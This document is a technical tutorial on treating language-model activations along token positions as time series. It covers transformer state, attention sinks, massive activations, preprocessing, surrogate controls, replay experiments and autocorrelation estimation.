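# Analysing language model activations across token positions as time series

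## What the activation series is and what counts as time

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. As it runs, it produces a vector of numbers, its activations, for each piece of text at each stage of processing. Arranged in the order of the text, these vectors form a time series with many channels. Neuroscientists collect the same kind of data when they record voltages at the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG), the firing of single cells (spike trains) or changes in blood oxygen (functional magnetic resonance imaging, fMRI), and they have spent decades developing methods to analyse it. Researchers now apply many of those methods to language models. The code often needs little change, but the results may need a different interpretation because most language models are transformers, which pass information from one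 moment to the next in an unusual way.

### From a sentence to an array of numbers

A tokeniser, a fixed program that runs before the model, cuts text into tokens. It might cut the sentence "The keys were in the drawer." into six words and a full stop, at positions 1 to 7. Short common words usually get one token each, but a rare word may take three or four. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) works through the arithmetic for GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and 768 units, so each vector holds 768 numbers. It can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

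The model first replaces each token with a learned vector and adds another learned vector that marks the position. The layers then revise the result, and the usual description of how they do this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far.

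Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling of the inputs, each layer makes two additions:

$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step where positions exchange information. At every position the layer computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. At "drawer", the query forms a dot product with the key at each position up to and including its own. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) turns these products into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

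$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The sums stop at $t$, so attention at "drawer" can use information from the earlier token "keys", but not the reverse. Each layer of GPT-2-small has twelve such attention heads in parallel, and each query, key and value has $d_k = 64$ numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into 50,257 probabilities, one for each candidate next token.

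Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value cache for reuse. In GPT-2-small, this cache grows by 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token.

One run over the example sentence therefore gives an array of 7 positions by 13 levels (the starting vectors and the output of 12 layers) by 768 units, or 69,888 numbers for the residual stream alone. An activation series is the sequence of vectors at one level. After layer 6, for example, it consists of the $T = 7$ vectors $h_1^{(6)}, \dots, h_7^{(6)}$. The series is called a trajectory when viewed as a path through 768-dimensional space.

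The analyst partly chooses what to count as a channel. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because if one rotated it, and rotated the matrices that read and write it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Unit 212 of the residual stream is therefore less like a nerve cell than it looks. The 3,072 neurons inside each MLP of GPT-2-small are closer counterparts, since the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. One can also choose a direction $u$ and follow the single number $y_t = h_t \cdot u$. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (Chachamovits, 2026) does this before taking a Fourier transform over positions. Sparse autoencoder features are directions of this sort, learned by a separate network. Each is active on few tokens and often has a meaning people can recognise.

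### Three axes that papers call time

Researchers also use "time" for things other than token position. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three "clocks" of a language model, which tick once per layer, once per training step and once per generated token.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats depth as time. It uses only the last token's vector in the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B, recorded before the attention step and before the MLP in every layer, which gives a series of 64 steps for each of 4,096 units. When a unit's activation is plotted against its rate of change, the average unit makes 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when the order of the layers is shuffled. These rotations occur over depth at a single token, so they are not evidence of rhythms over the words of a text. The architecture fixes the length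 of a series over depth, and each layer has its own weights, so the rule of change differs at each step. Along token positions, the same weights apply at every step, and the series is as long as the text, up to the model's limit.

A series over training follows one quantity through successive versions of a model. A study can also combine axes. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure correlations between token positions and track how they develop while a small transformer trains.

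Pakniyat complains that control-theory accounts routinely confuse the pass through the layers with the generation of tokens. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish horizontal trajectories, which follow the newest token from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, from vertical ones, which follow a single token up through the layers. In what follows, time means token position, and trajectories are horizontal.

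### Where the state lies

In a recurrent network, the older design for processing text, a hidden state passes from each step to the next:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the new input. Everything the network retains of the past passes through $s_t$, and a rule fitted from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ estimates something the network actually computes.

A standard transformer has no such rule within a layer. By the equations above, $h_{t+1}^{(\ell)}$ depends on $h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_{t+1}^{(\ell-1)}$, the vectors one layer down at all positions so far, and not on its left-hand neighbour $h_t^{(\ell)}$. If we overwrite the vector at "the" (position 5) with zeros after layer 6, the vector at "drawer" after layer 6 stays the same, and the change can first reach "drawer" in layer 7, through attention. If we overwrite position 5 after layer 12 instead, no activation at any other position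 changes. In a recurrent network, either change would directly affect the next hidden state.

Neighbouring vectors in an activation series can still resemble each other closely, because they are computed from nearly the same earlier vectors and adjacent words tend to concern the same things. A fitted rule that predicts $h_{t+1}^{(\ell)}$ from $h_t^{(\ell)}$ may therefore work well because the two vectors share causes. This accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting neuroscience-style analyses of transformers.

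The restriction also limits what a model can do. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) observed that a layer can use only lower-level representations of the past, even though higher-level ones already exist, and proposed a design that makes those available. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) tested the effect of the restriction on a task in which a model must apply a sequence of reorderings to five objects and report the final arrangement. A two-layer transformer solved sequences of up to 6 reorderings but performed at chance from 12 on. A model of the same depth that also passed its output at each position to the next, trained for the same number of steps, solved every length in the training range, up to 16.

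A transformer has a state in the technical sense: something that, together with the next input, determines everything that follows. Pakniyat proves that the key-value cache is such a state. If $X_t$ is the cache after $t$ tokens and $w_{t+1}$ is the next token, then $X_{t+1} = \varphi(X_t, w_{t+1})$ for a fixed function $\varphi$, and $X_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ also determine the model's next prediction exactly. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) uses the same formulation. For this reason, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state has no size limit.

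Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, add that the cache holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream, because keys and values are fixed projections of it. When they removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything, each model generated the same 30 tokens as before. They also show that the vectors at all positions up to $t$ in any one layer determine the next-token probabilities. The vector at $t$ alone is enough only after the final layer, and then only for the next token. To generate later tokens, the model also needs the lower-layer vectors at earlier positions, because each new token must pass through those layers.

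Each sample in an activation series is only a small part of the state, one row of a growing table whose earlier rows don't change. The model can therefore look up a word from 900 positions back in its original form, even if the intervening activations contain no trace of it. In a recurrent network, by contrast, content that reappears after an absence must have survived somewhere in the hidden state.

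The series changes as the table grows. At every layer, the vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, as Cagnetta and Acevedo note, because no tokens come before it. Later positions often attend heavily to position 1, a pattern called an attention sink. By position 1,000, a vector can draw on a thousand tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) measured the effect in two pretrained models and found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rises steadily with position, and that their correlation over time differs from one part of the sequence to another. An artificial stationary series, one whose statistical properties do not change with position, had nearly the same correlations throughout.

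Some recent models break the rule that nothing passes along within a layer. Their linear-attention layers keep a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size and update it at each token. In the notation of *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), the simplest version is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\mathsf T} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

This is a recurrent state in the ordinary sense, and its fixed size limits how much it can hold. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement that *HydraHead* (2026) describes as already in industrial use, multiplies the old contents by a factor that depends on the input, so they fade at a controlled rate. Hybrid models such as Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), ordinary attention retrieves information in such hybrids, while linear attention helps determine what it retrieves. How to interpret dynamics along token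 positions therefore depends on which kind of layer the recording comes from.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Under teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the whole text. The model makes a prediction at every position, but its predictions are not fed back as input. Training works this way too. The hardware processes all positions in parallel, so "keys" and "drawer" pass through layer 1 at the same time, and the positions have an order in time only because the model can't read ahead. Rhythms and slow drifts in such a series may simply reflect the text.

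In free generation, the model chooses a token, appends it to the text and reads the result. Tirosh and colleagues describe two channels that connect positions during this process. Attention carries information upward, from lower layers at earlier positions to higher layers at later ones. The chosen token is the only path from the top of the network back to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it can carry at most about 17 bits. For GPT-2-small the limit is under 16 bits, while the vector at the top of the network holds 768 numbers. This feedback loop makes it reasonable to treat generation as a dynamical system that can settle or diverge.

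Pakniyat proves that adding a token never changes the vectors at earlier positions. A model therefore produces the same activation series, apart from rounding, when it generates a paragraph freely and when the finished paragraph is fed back to it under teacher forcing. The two conditions differ in where the text comes from, which matters once an experimenter disturbs the model. Under teacher forcing the effects spread only through attention, but in free generation the disturbance can also change the next word and everything after it.

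### How the recording compares with EEG, spikes and fMRI

| Recording | What one value measures | Spacing | Coverage | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | Summed voltage of very many cells | Milliseconds | Tens to hundreds of scalp sites | Muscles, eye movements, amplifier |
| Spike trains | Firing of one cell | Milliseconds | A small fraction of the cells | Missed or misattributed spikes |
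| fMRI | Blood oxygen in a small block of tissue | A second or so | Whole brain, coarsely | Scanner, head movement, slow blood response |
| Activation series | Exact value of one unit | One token | Every unit | None from the measurement |

The analogy with time is loosest in the spacing of samples, because a token has no physical duration. "Drawer" and the full stop each count as one sample, and a different tokeniser could give the same sentence more or fewer samples. Frequencies are in cycles per token, with a maximum of 0.5, and cannot be meaningfully converted to hertz. Generation takes a roughly constant time per token on a given machine, but that time does not affect the computation.

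In most other respects, a model is easier to study than a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists the advantages: researchers can record every neuron without noise, for as many stimuli as they like, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. They can also inspect the connections and their strengths, and other laboratories can study the identical network. Brain researchers average over repeated presentations of a stimulus to suppress noise. Repeating a sentence to a model would give the same numbers, so any averaging has to be over different texts, and it removes variation that comes from their content.

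Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that repeated runs of a model on the same input can produce different outputs because of floating-point rounding combined with the way a graphics processor groups its inputs. Keeping the hardware, batch size and numerical precision constant removes most of the problem, and teacher forcing prevents small differences from leading to different words.

### The methods in outline

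The analyst first prepares the series by centring it, dealing with outlying positions and units, and building surrogates, which are altered data that keep some properties of the original and destroy the one under test. Autocorrelation then measures how closely a series resembles itself a given number of positions earlier. Frequency analysis splits it into slow and fast components. For an event-locked average, the analyst aligns many stretches of activation on the same kind of event, such as the end of a sentence, and takes their mean. Geometric methods treat the series as a path and measure its shape, for example its curvature, the angle between successive steps. In a state-space model, a hidden state evolves by a fixed rule and generates the observed values, and the analyst estimates that rule. Stability analysis, which has had its clearest successes in recurrent networks, tests whether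 small disturbances grow or die away and whether trajectories settle down. Measures of coupling estimate how much the activity of two units has in common. These methods all describe recorded activations, while intervention changes the running model, for instance by ablating (removing) a component or direction, to test whether the pattern affects what the model does.

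## Preparing the series and choosing controls

Each of these methods starts from a table of numbers with one row per token position and one column per unit. How the table is built can create or hide the pattern an analyst is looking for. Ugail and Howard (2026) followed a typical EEG procedure in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers of 1,024 units, generate 256 tokens after a prompt. They drew 32 units at random from each of four layers and kept the same 128 units for every run. They then z-scored each unit, subtracting its mean over the 256 positions and dividing by its standard deviation. Most of these steps, though standard for scalp electrodes, need to be re-examined for transformer activations.

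### What to record

Residual-stream units are the easiest to record, but the stream has no privileged basis, so 128 of them are a sample of mostly arbitrary axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change dot products or distances between whole vectors, so measures built on these don't depend on the choice of axes. Z-scoring each unit separately does depend on that choice, which isn't a problem for MLP neurons.

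Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but they can switch off briefly in the middle of an active stretch. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that a gap of exactly one token followed 5–11% of a typical feature's active runs. Counting these gaps as part of the run raised the mean run length by 10–44%, depending on the layer. Many of the gaps may come from the autoencoder, which sets weak values to zero or allows only a fixed number of features per token.

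*Priors in Time* gives a more general reason for caution. An autoencoder's usual training objective scores each token separately, which amounts to assuming that concepts at one position are independent of those at the next. If the activations need more features than the autoencoder allows, two nearly identical vectors can get different sets of features, so a smooth path can look like a series of jumps.

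An attention head can be reduced to one number per position, such as the weight $a_{t,1}$ it gives to the first token. This weight drifts simply because later positions have more tokens to attend to; a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) therefore averages the weight only over the second half of each text, where every token has many others to attend to.

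### Tokens or words

Studies that compare models with human readers usually need one value per word, even when a word spans several tokens. Averaging over the tokens lowers the variance of longer words. If the vectors of a four-token word vary independently around a common value with variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/4$, while a one-token word keeps the full $\sigma^2$. Passages full of rare words, which tend to be split into more tokens, will therefore seem to vary less than the rest just because of the averaging. Taking only the last token of each word avoids this, and that token's vector is also the only one that can contain information from the whole word.

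It is better to keep tokens as the time step for claims about the model's own computation, because the model processes text as tokens. Converting to words also rescales the frequency axis. In a text with 1.3 tokens per word, 0.1 cycles per token becomes 0.13 cycles per word.

### Means and drift

Let $x_{i,t}$ be the vector at position $t$ of text $i$, with $N$ texts of $T$ tokens each. An analyst can subtract two different averages:

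$$\bar x_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{i,t}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_{i,t}-\bar x_t\right)$$

The positional mean $\bar x_t$ captures the part of the activation at position $t$ that doesn't depend on the text. In GPT-2 this includes the learned position vector. If that vector changes smoothly with $t$, it looks like a slow rhythm present in every text, and averaging over more texts makes the rhythm clearer. Cagnetta and Acevedo show that subtracting $\bar x_t$ removes the position vector completely at the input. In deeper layers, subtracting it removes only the average effect of position and leaves any interaction with content. They computed $\bar x_t$ from 500 samples cut to the same length. Generated text needs extra care because the first generated token sits at a different position in each run when the prompts differ in length.

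The text mean $m_i$ captures what all positions in a text share, such as its topic or language. Whether to remove it depends on the claim. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that much of the correlation between distant positions in deep layers came from this shared part, but they don't call it an artefact, because a topic is real information. An analyst studying how activations change along a text should subtract it. The remaining vectors then sum to zero, which gives pairs of different positions an average correlation of $-1/(T-1)$. This is negligible for 256 tokens (−0.004) but not for a seven-token sentence (−0.17).

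A single text gives no positional mean to subtract, so the usual substitute is to fit a straight line to each unit's activations and subtract that. This also removes any real gradual build-up over the text. Subtracting a positional mean or a line doesn't make the series stationary, because the correlations also change with position.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In most current models, a few units have extreme values at a few positions, often several orders of magnitude larger than typical values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen families.

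The first token is the usual site because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text and turns its vector towards one particular direction $s$. In an early layer, the MLP's output in a few units $k$ grows with the square of the input's projection on that direction:

$$f_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large. The resulting value enters the residual stream and stays there, because the following layers add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end of the network another MLP adds almost the same value with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B the spike appears in layer 2 and disappears in layer 31 of 32.

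Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the first position, and more than 98% of the tokens produced a spike in each of seven models. Full stops and line breaks can also produce a spike later in the text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

Spiking tokens also tend to be attention sinks. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This leaves a spiking token's vector with a few large entries and the rest close to zero, so its key is nearly the same in every text. Many heads learn to attend to such tokens by default. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes the need for a default to the softmax, whose weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant.

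Sinks don't require spikes, though. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling after each attention or MLP step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. A model with much smaller spikes can therefore still have heads whose series mostly track the first token.

In GPT-2, the first token draws heavy attention because of its position. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran 300 texts of 40 tokens through the 12-layer model. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut this to under 2%. Erasing the first word's own vector left it at 56%, so choosing a different opening word does not fix the problem.

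The affected layers can also differ between texts. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) found that in Qwen3 the sink first appeared at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. Recordings from layer 5 would therefore mix prompts where the sink has formed with prompts where it hasn't.

A single spike can badly distort the statistics of a series. If a unit has 256 values of unit variance and the first is replaced by 100, the sum of squares becomes about $255 + 100^2 = 10{,}255$, and the spike accounts for 97.5% of it. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 6.3, so z-scoring shrinks the other 255 values to a spread of about 0.16. If neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.9 before, their estimated correlation falls to roughly 0.02. The power spectrum would be nearly flat, and the first axis of a principal component analysis that included the unit would capture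 that one token.

The simplest precaution is to drop position 1 before computing any mean or variance. Ugail and Howard did this in effect, because they recorded only during generation. Dropping one position doesn't remove later spikes. Subtracting the positional mean doesn't remove them either, because the full stops where they can occur fall at different positions in different texts. The subtraction can also distort texts that have no spike. With 500 texts, a spike of 100 at position 40 of one text raises the mean there by 0.2, so subtracting the mean lowers the other 499 texts by 0.2 at that position.

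Cagnetta and Acevedo used a more general rule when they checked how well autoencoders reconstruct activations. They excluded any token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of tokens in each of five models, but in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B the excluded tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. For their correlations, they instead clipped all values to the 5th and 95th percentiles. They repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B without clipping and got nearly the same result. This check is worth repeating in other studies because clipping at those percentiles alters a tenth of the data.

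### Shuffles, random text and untrained networks

A pattern that survives this preparation may still have a trivial explanation, which a control can rule out. For each control, the analyst computes a statistic on the real data and on $n$ surrogates, then counts the $b$ surrogates whose values match or exceed the real one. If the trivial explanation is true, the probability of a value at least this large is about $(b+1)/(n+1)$, so 99 surrogates can give a probability as low as 0.01. The independent observations are texts, not tokens. Ugail and Howard note a related weakness in their own design, where some runs shared a prompt because they drew 15 runs per condition from 10 prompts with replacement.

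The simplest control is to shuffle the recorded vectors within each text, which changes only their order. *Priors in Time* uses this for one of its surrogates. Cagnetta and Acevedo used both this shuffle and one across the whole collection of texts to find out why features in deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B stay active for longer. In the original order, the mean run of consecutive active tokens grew from 1.1 at the input to 1.8 in deeper layers. Shuffling within texts kept it between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer. Shuffling across texts reduced it to $1/(1-f)$, the value for a feature that switches on independently at each token with frequency $f$. Most of the growth therefore came from the order of the tokens, and a little from features that are common in some texts and rare in others.

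Comparison with a full shuffle is an easy test to pass, because almost any series driven by language has some correlation between neighbours. A harder test uses a surrogate that keeps some of the series' memory. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) compared sequences of word vectors with a full shuffle and with a surrogate that matched the overall long-range memory of the token ranks. Neither reproduced the bursts in the real sequence, so long-range memory alone could not explain them.

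Shuffling the text before the model reads it is a different experiment, since the model then computes new activations. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) explains that shuffling at any level keeps the frequency of the shuffled elements and disrupts their order. Shuffling words destroys the grammar as well as the order of ideas, so shuffling whole sentences, which keeps the grammar, is the better control for a claim about topics or arguments. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which relates models to brain recordings, adds two variants: reversing the context, and resetting it at each sentence so that the model can't use anything earlier.

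Random text goes further and removes everything about language except, optionally, the frequency of each token. Very artificial text can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. When Fu and colleagues fed five models a single repeated word, the attention sink vanished in Llama 2 and Bloom but persisted in GPT-2 and GPT-OSS. A difference between real and artificial text in Llama 2 might therefore reflect only the loss of the sink, and the analyst should check for that first.

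An untrained network has the same architecture and tokeniser as the trained one but random weights. If it shows the same pattern on the same texts, training did not create that pattern. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) tested whether the layer at which a model settles on a word helps to predict how long people take to read it. The measure improved reading-time predictions by 0.22 millinats per word in trained models (a nat is a unit of information), but the average change in four untrained models was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

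Cagnetta and Acevedo found, however, that their five-layer transformer had correlated activations even before training. The correlation was the same at every distance and grew from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. With random weights, attention is almost uniform, so each position receives roughly the average of everything before it. Two positions resemble each other because they average over many of the same earlier positions. Training removed this component. A weak correlation that is the same at every distance therefore need not be due to language or learning.

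### Phase randomisation

Shuffling destroys all correlation over time. To ask whether a series contains anything beyond its correlations, the analyst needs surrogates that keep them, and the standard tool comes from physics. Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, describe the method and its pitfalls. For one unit with values $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$, the steps are:

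1. Remove spikes and drift, and trim the series so that its two ends roughly match in value and slope. The method treats the series as one period of a repeating signal, so a jump between the ends counts as part of the data.
2. Compute the Fourier transform, $X_k = \sum_t x_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}$. Each $X_k$ has an amplitude, which gives the strength of that frequency, and a phase, which gives its alignment.
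3. For each $k$ between 0 and $T/2$, draw a random angle $\phi_k$ between 0 and $2\pi$ and replace $X_k$ by $X_k e^{i\phi_k}$.
4. Set $X_{T-k}$ to the complex conjugate of the new $X_k$, so that the result consists of real numbers. Leave $X_0$ alone, and $X_{T/2}$ too if $T$ is even.
5. Transform back, and repeat with new angles for each surrogate.

The surrogate has the same power at every frequency as the original, and therefore the same autocorrelation (apart from the wrap-around at the ends). It loses everything that depends on how the phases of different frequencies line up, such as sudden jumps or bursts.

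A phase-randomised surrogate tends to have a bell-shaped distribution of values. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero at most positions, so it would differ from its surrogates for that reason alone. An iterative version of the method fixes this by alternately imposing the original values and the original Fourier amplitudes until the series stops changing.

A leftover spike can make the test report nonlinear structure that isn't there. Hegger and colleagues built a series with no structure beyond its correlations and a fixed distortion of its values, then inserted an artefact at samples 200 to 220. The Fourier method spread the artefact across each surrogate, so the real series looked more predictable than the surrogates and the test wrongly reported nonlinear structure. In the 256-value example, every surrogate would be noise with a standard deviation of about 6.3, while the real series varies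 little after its first token. If spikes can't be cut out, a slower method reorders the values until they reproduce a chosen autocorrelation, and it can leave the artefact in place.

The surrogates are also stationary, and activation series generally are not. A difference between a series and its surrogates may therefore mean only that the series' statistical properties change along the text. *Priors in Time* checks for this with another surrogate, which replaces each entry in the table of similarities between positions with the average over all pairs the same distance apart. The real table differs from the averaged one only where similarity at a given distance changes with position.

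With many units, the analyst must also choose between drawing new angles for each unit and using the same angles for all. Independent angles keep each unit's own rhythm and break every relation between units. They suit the claim that two units are coupled, because two unrelated slow series often appear correlated by chance. If the analyst adds the same $\phi_k$ to both units, the angle cancels in the product that measures their relation:

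$$X_k e^{i\phi_k}\,\overline{Y_k e^{i\phi_k}} = X_k \overline{Y_k}$$

Adding the same random angle to every unit's phase at each frequency preserves all linear correlations between the units, at every delay. These surrogates are useful for testing claims that something goes beyond linear correlation, for instance that a trajectory has an unusual shape. The units must share the added angle, not the final phase, because giving every unit the same final phase would synchronise them perfectly. Sharing the added angle also means that the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream, because the procedure treats every direction alike.

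Two simpler controls can be used to test coupling between units. A circular shift moves one unit's series along by a random number of positions and wraps the end round to the start. This preserves everything within each series but misaligns any dependence on position that the two units share. The other control pairs one unit's series from one text with the other unit's series from a different text. This keeps the shared dependence aligned, so it is the stricter control when both units respond to position.

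### Replay

None of these surrogates deals with the fact that a model under different conditions usually writes different text. Suppose an experimenter damages a model $M$ to get $M'$, lets both write, and finds that a statistic $S$ of their activations differs. If $w$ and $w'$ are the two texts, the difference has two parts:

$$S(M',w') - S(M,w) = \big[S(M,w') - S(M,w)\big] + \big[S(M',w') - S(M,w')\big]$$

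The first bracket is the effect of the text and the second is the effect of the damage. To separate them, the experimenter feeds $w'$ to the unaltered model under teacher forcing and records $S(M,w')$. This procedure, called replay, requires one extra run per text.

Ugail and Howard's study shows why it matters. They compared five conditions: complex prompts, prompts to repeat a phrase, very random sampling, a model without 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of layers 20 to 23, and a model with noise added to the weights in the same layers. An index of long-range correlation and changing synchrony was highest for the intact model on complex prompts. They interpret the lower values in the damaged models as changes that propagated through the system. But they recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which lie below the damage, and information within a transformer only moves upwards. Given the same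 tokens, those layers produce the same activations in the damaged and intact models, so the damage could affect them only by changing which words the model wrote. Repetition and random sampling don't alter the weights. Every difference between the five conditions therefore comes from differences in the text, and replay would have made the second bracket exactly zero.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses replay to look for an effect beyond the text. The researchers steered a model (altered its activations as it ran) during the parts of a session that concerned one of two options. They then switched the steering off and had the model choose. The steering could influence the choice through the words it had produced or through traces in the key-value cache. To separate the two, they replayed the same tokens without steering to rebuild the cache, then measured the preference again.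 Any preference that remained was due to the words, and any difference from the preference measured with the original cache was due to the traces.

A replay should be checked to confirm that it reproduces the original when nothing has changed. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the first 64 tokens of an answer and reran the model with its access to the image either open or blocked during the question. Under the original condition, the model continued exactly as before in all 400 cases checked. Text after the first 64 tokens could still diverge, so a longer comparison would need the whole text held constant.

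### Which control for which claim

Most claims need one main control, in addition to removing spikes and the positional mean. Two controls in the table concern layers and interventions. *The Depth of a Prediction* also permuted the order of the layers, which removed the effect it reported. Yang and Song compared their changes to a model's activations with random changes of the same size.

| Claim | Control | Explanation it rules out |
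| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations depend on their order in the text | Shuffle the recorded vectors within each text | Some features are simply frequent in that text |
| The pattern follows grammar | Run the model on text with shuffled words | Vocabulary alone |
| The pattern follows topic or argument | Run the model on text with shuffled sentences | Structure within sentences |
| The pattern is specific to language | Run the model on random text, and check that the sink is still there | A response to any input |
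| The model learned the pattern | Run an untrained network on the same texts | Architecture and tokeniser |
| The series has structure beyond its correlations | Phase-randomise with the same angles for all units | Linear correlation within and between units |
| Two units are coupled | Phase-randomise with independent angles, or pair series from different texts | Chance alignment of slow series, or (with different texts) a shared response to position |
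| Correlations change along the text | Average the similarities at each distance | A fixed correlation at each distance |
| Damage, steering or sampling changed the dynamics | Replay the text through the unaltered model | The model wrote different words |
| The effect depends on the order of the layers | Permute the layers | Any set of values from the same layers |
| A direction affects the output | Make random changes of the same size | Any disturbance of that size |

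## How long activations stay correlated

An activation vector usually resembles the ones just before it, and the autocorrelation function measures how this resemblance fades with distance. The function determines how many independent observations a text provides. It also gives a rough idea of how long a model keeps representing the same thing, although a text that stays on one subject can produce long correlations even in a model that carries no information forward from earlier tokens.

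### Definition and estimation

For a single unit with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is $\rho(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[x_{t-\tau}\,x_t]/\sigma^2$. For whole vectors, Cagnetta and Acevedo replace the product with a dot product:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\big], \qquad \phi_t = \frac{h_t^{(\ell)}-\bar h_t^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_t^{(\ell)}-\bar h_t^{(\ell)}\|^2}}$$

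Here $\bar h_t$ is the positional mean and the expectation is over texts. The value is 1 at lag 0 and close to 0 when activations at the two positions are unrelated. Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change it. It measures only content that a layer writes in the same direction at both positions. If a model marked a plural subject along one direction at position 10 and along a perpendicular direction at position 20, that content would add nothing to $c_\ell(10)$.

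To estimate the autocorrelation function from texts of equal length, the analyst takes the dot product of each text's last vector with the vector $\tau$ positions earlier, then averages over texts. With $N$ texts, the sampling error is about $1/\sqrt{dN}$, where $d$ is the number of directions over which the vectors effectively spread. For 500 texts and $d = 100$, the error is about 0.0045. With only one text, the analyst must average over positions instead, which assumes the series is stationary and leaves few pairs at long lags.

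The integrated autocorrelation $\chi_\ell = \sum_\tau c_\ell(\tau)$ summarises the curve in one number. If the correlation shrinks by a factor $r$ with each token, the sum from lag 1 onwards is $r/(1-r)$, or 9 tokens for $r = 0.9$. Positive and negative correlations could cancel in the sum, but Cagnetta and Acevedo didn't see this in their models. For very slowly fading correlations, analysts also use detrended fluctuation analysis, which belongs with the measures of synchrony.

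### Effective sample size

Correlated values partly repeat one another, so a text of $T$ tokens contains fewer than $T$ independent observations. The variance of a unit's average over the text shows how many:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{T}\right)\rho(\tau)\right]$$

If $\rho(\tau) = r^\tau$ and the text is long, the bracket approaches $1 + 2r/(1-r) = (1+r)/(1-r)$. Independent values would give $\sigma^2/T$, so the series is worth

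$$T_{\mathrm{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent values. For 256 tokens and $r = 0.9$, this comes to $256 \times 0.1/1.9$, or about 13. The standard error of the unit's mean is then $0.27\sigma$, not the $0.06\sigma$ that one would get by counting tokens.

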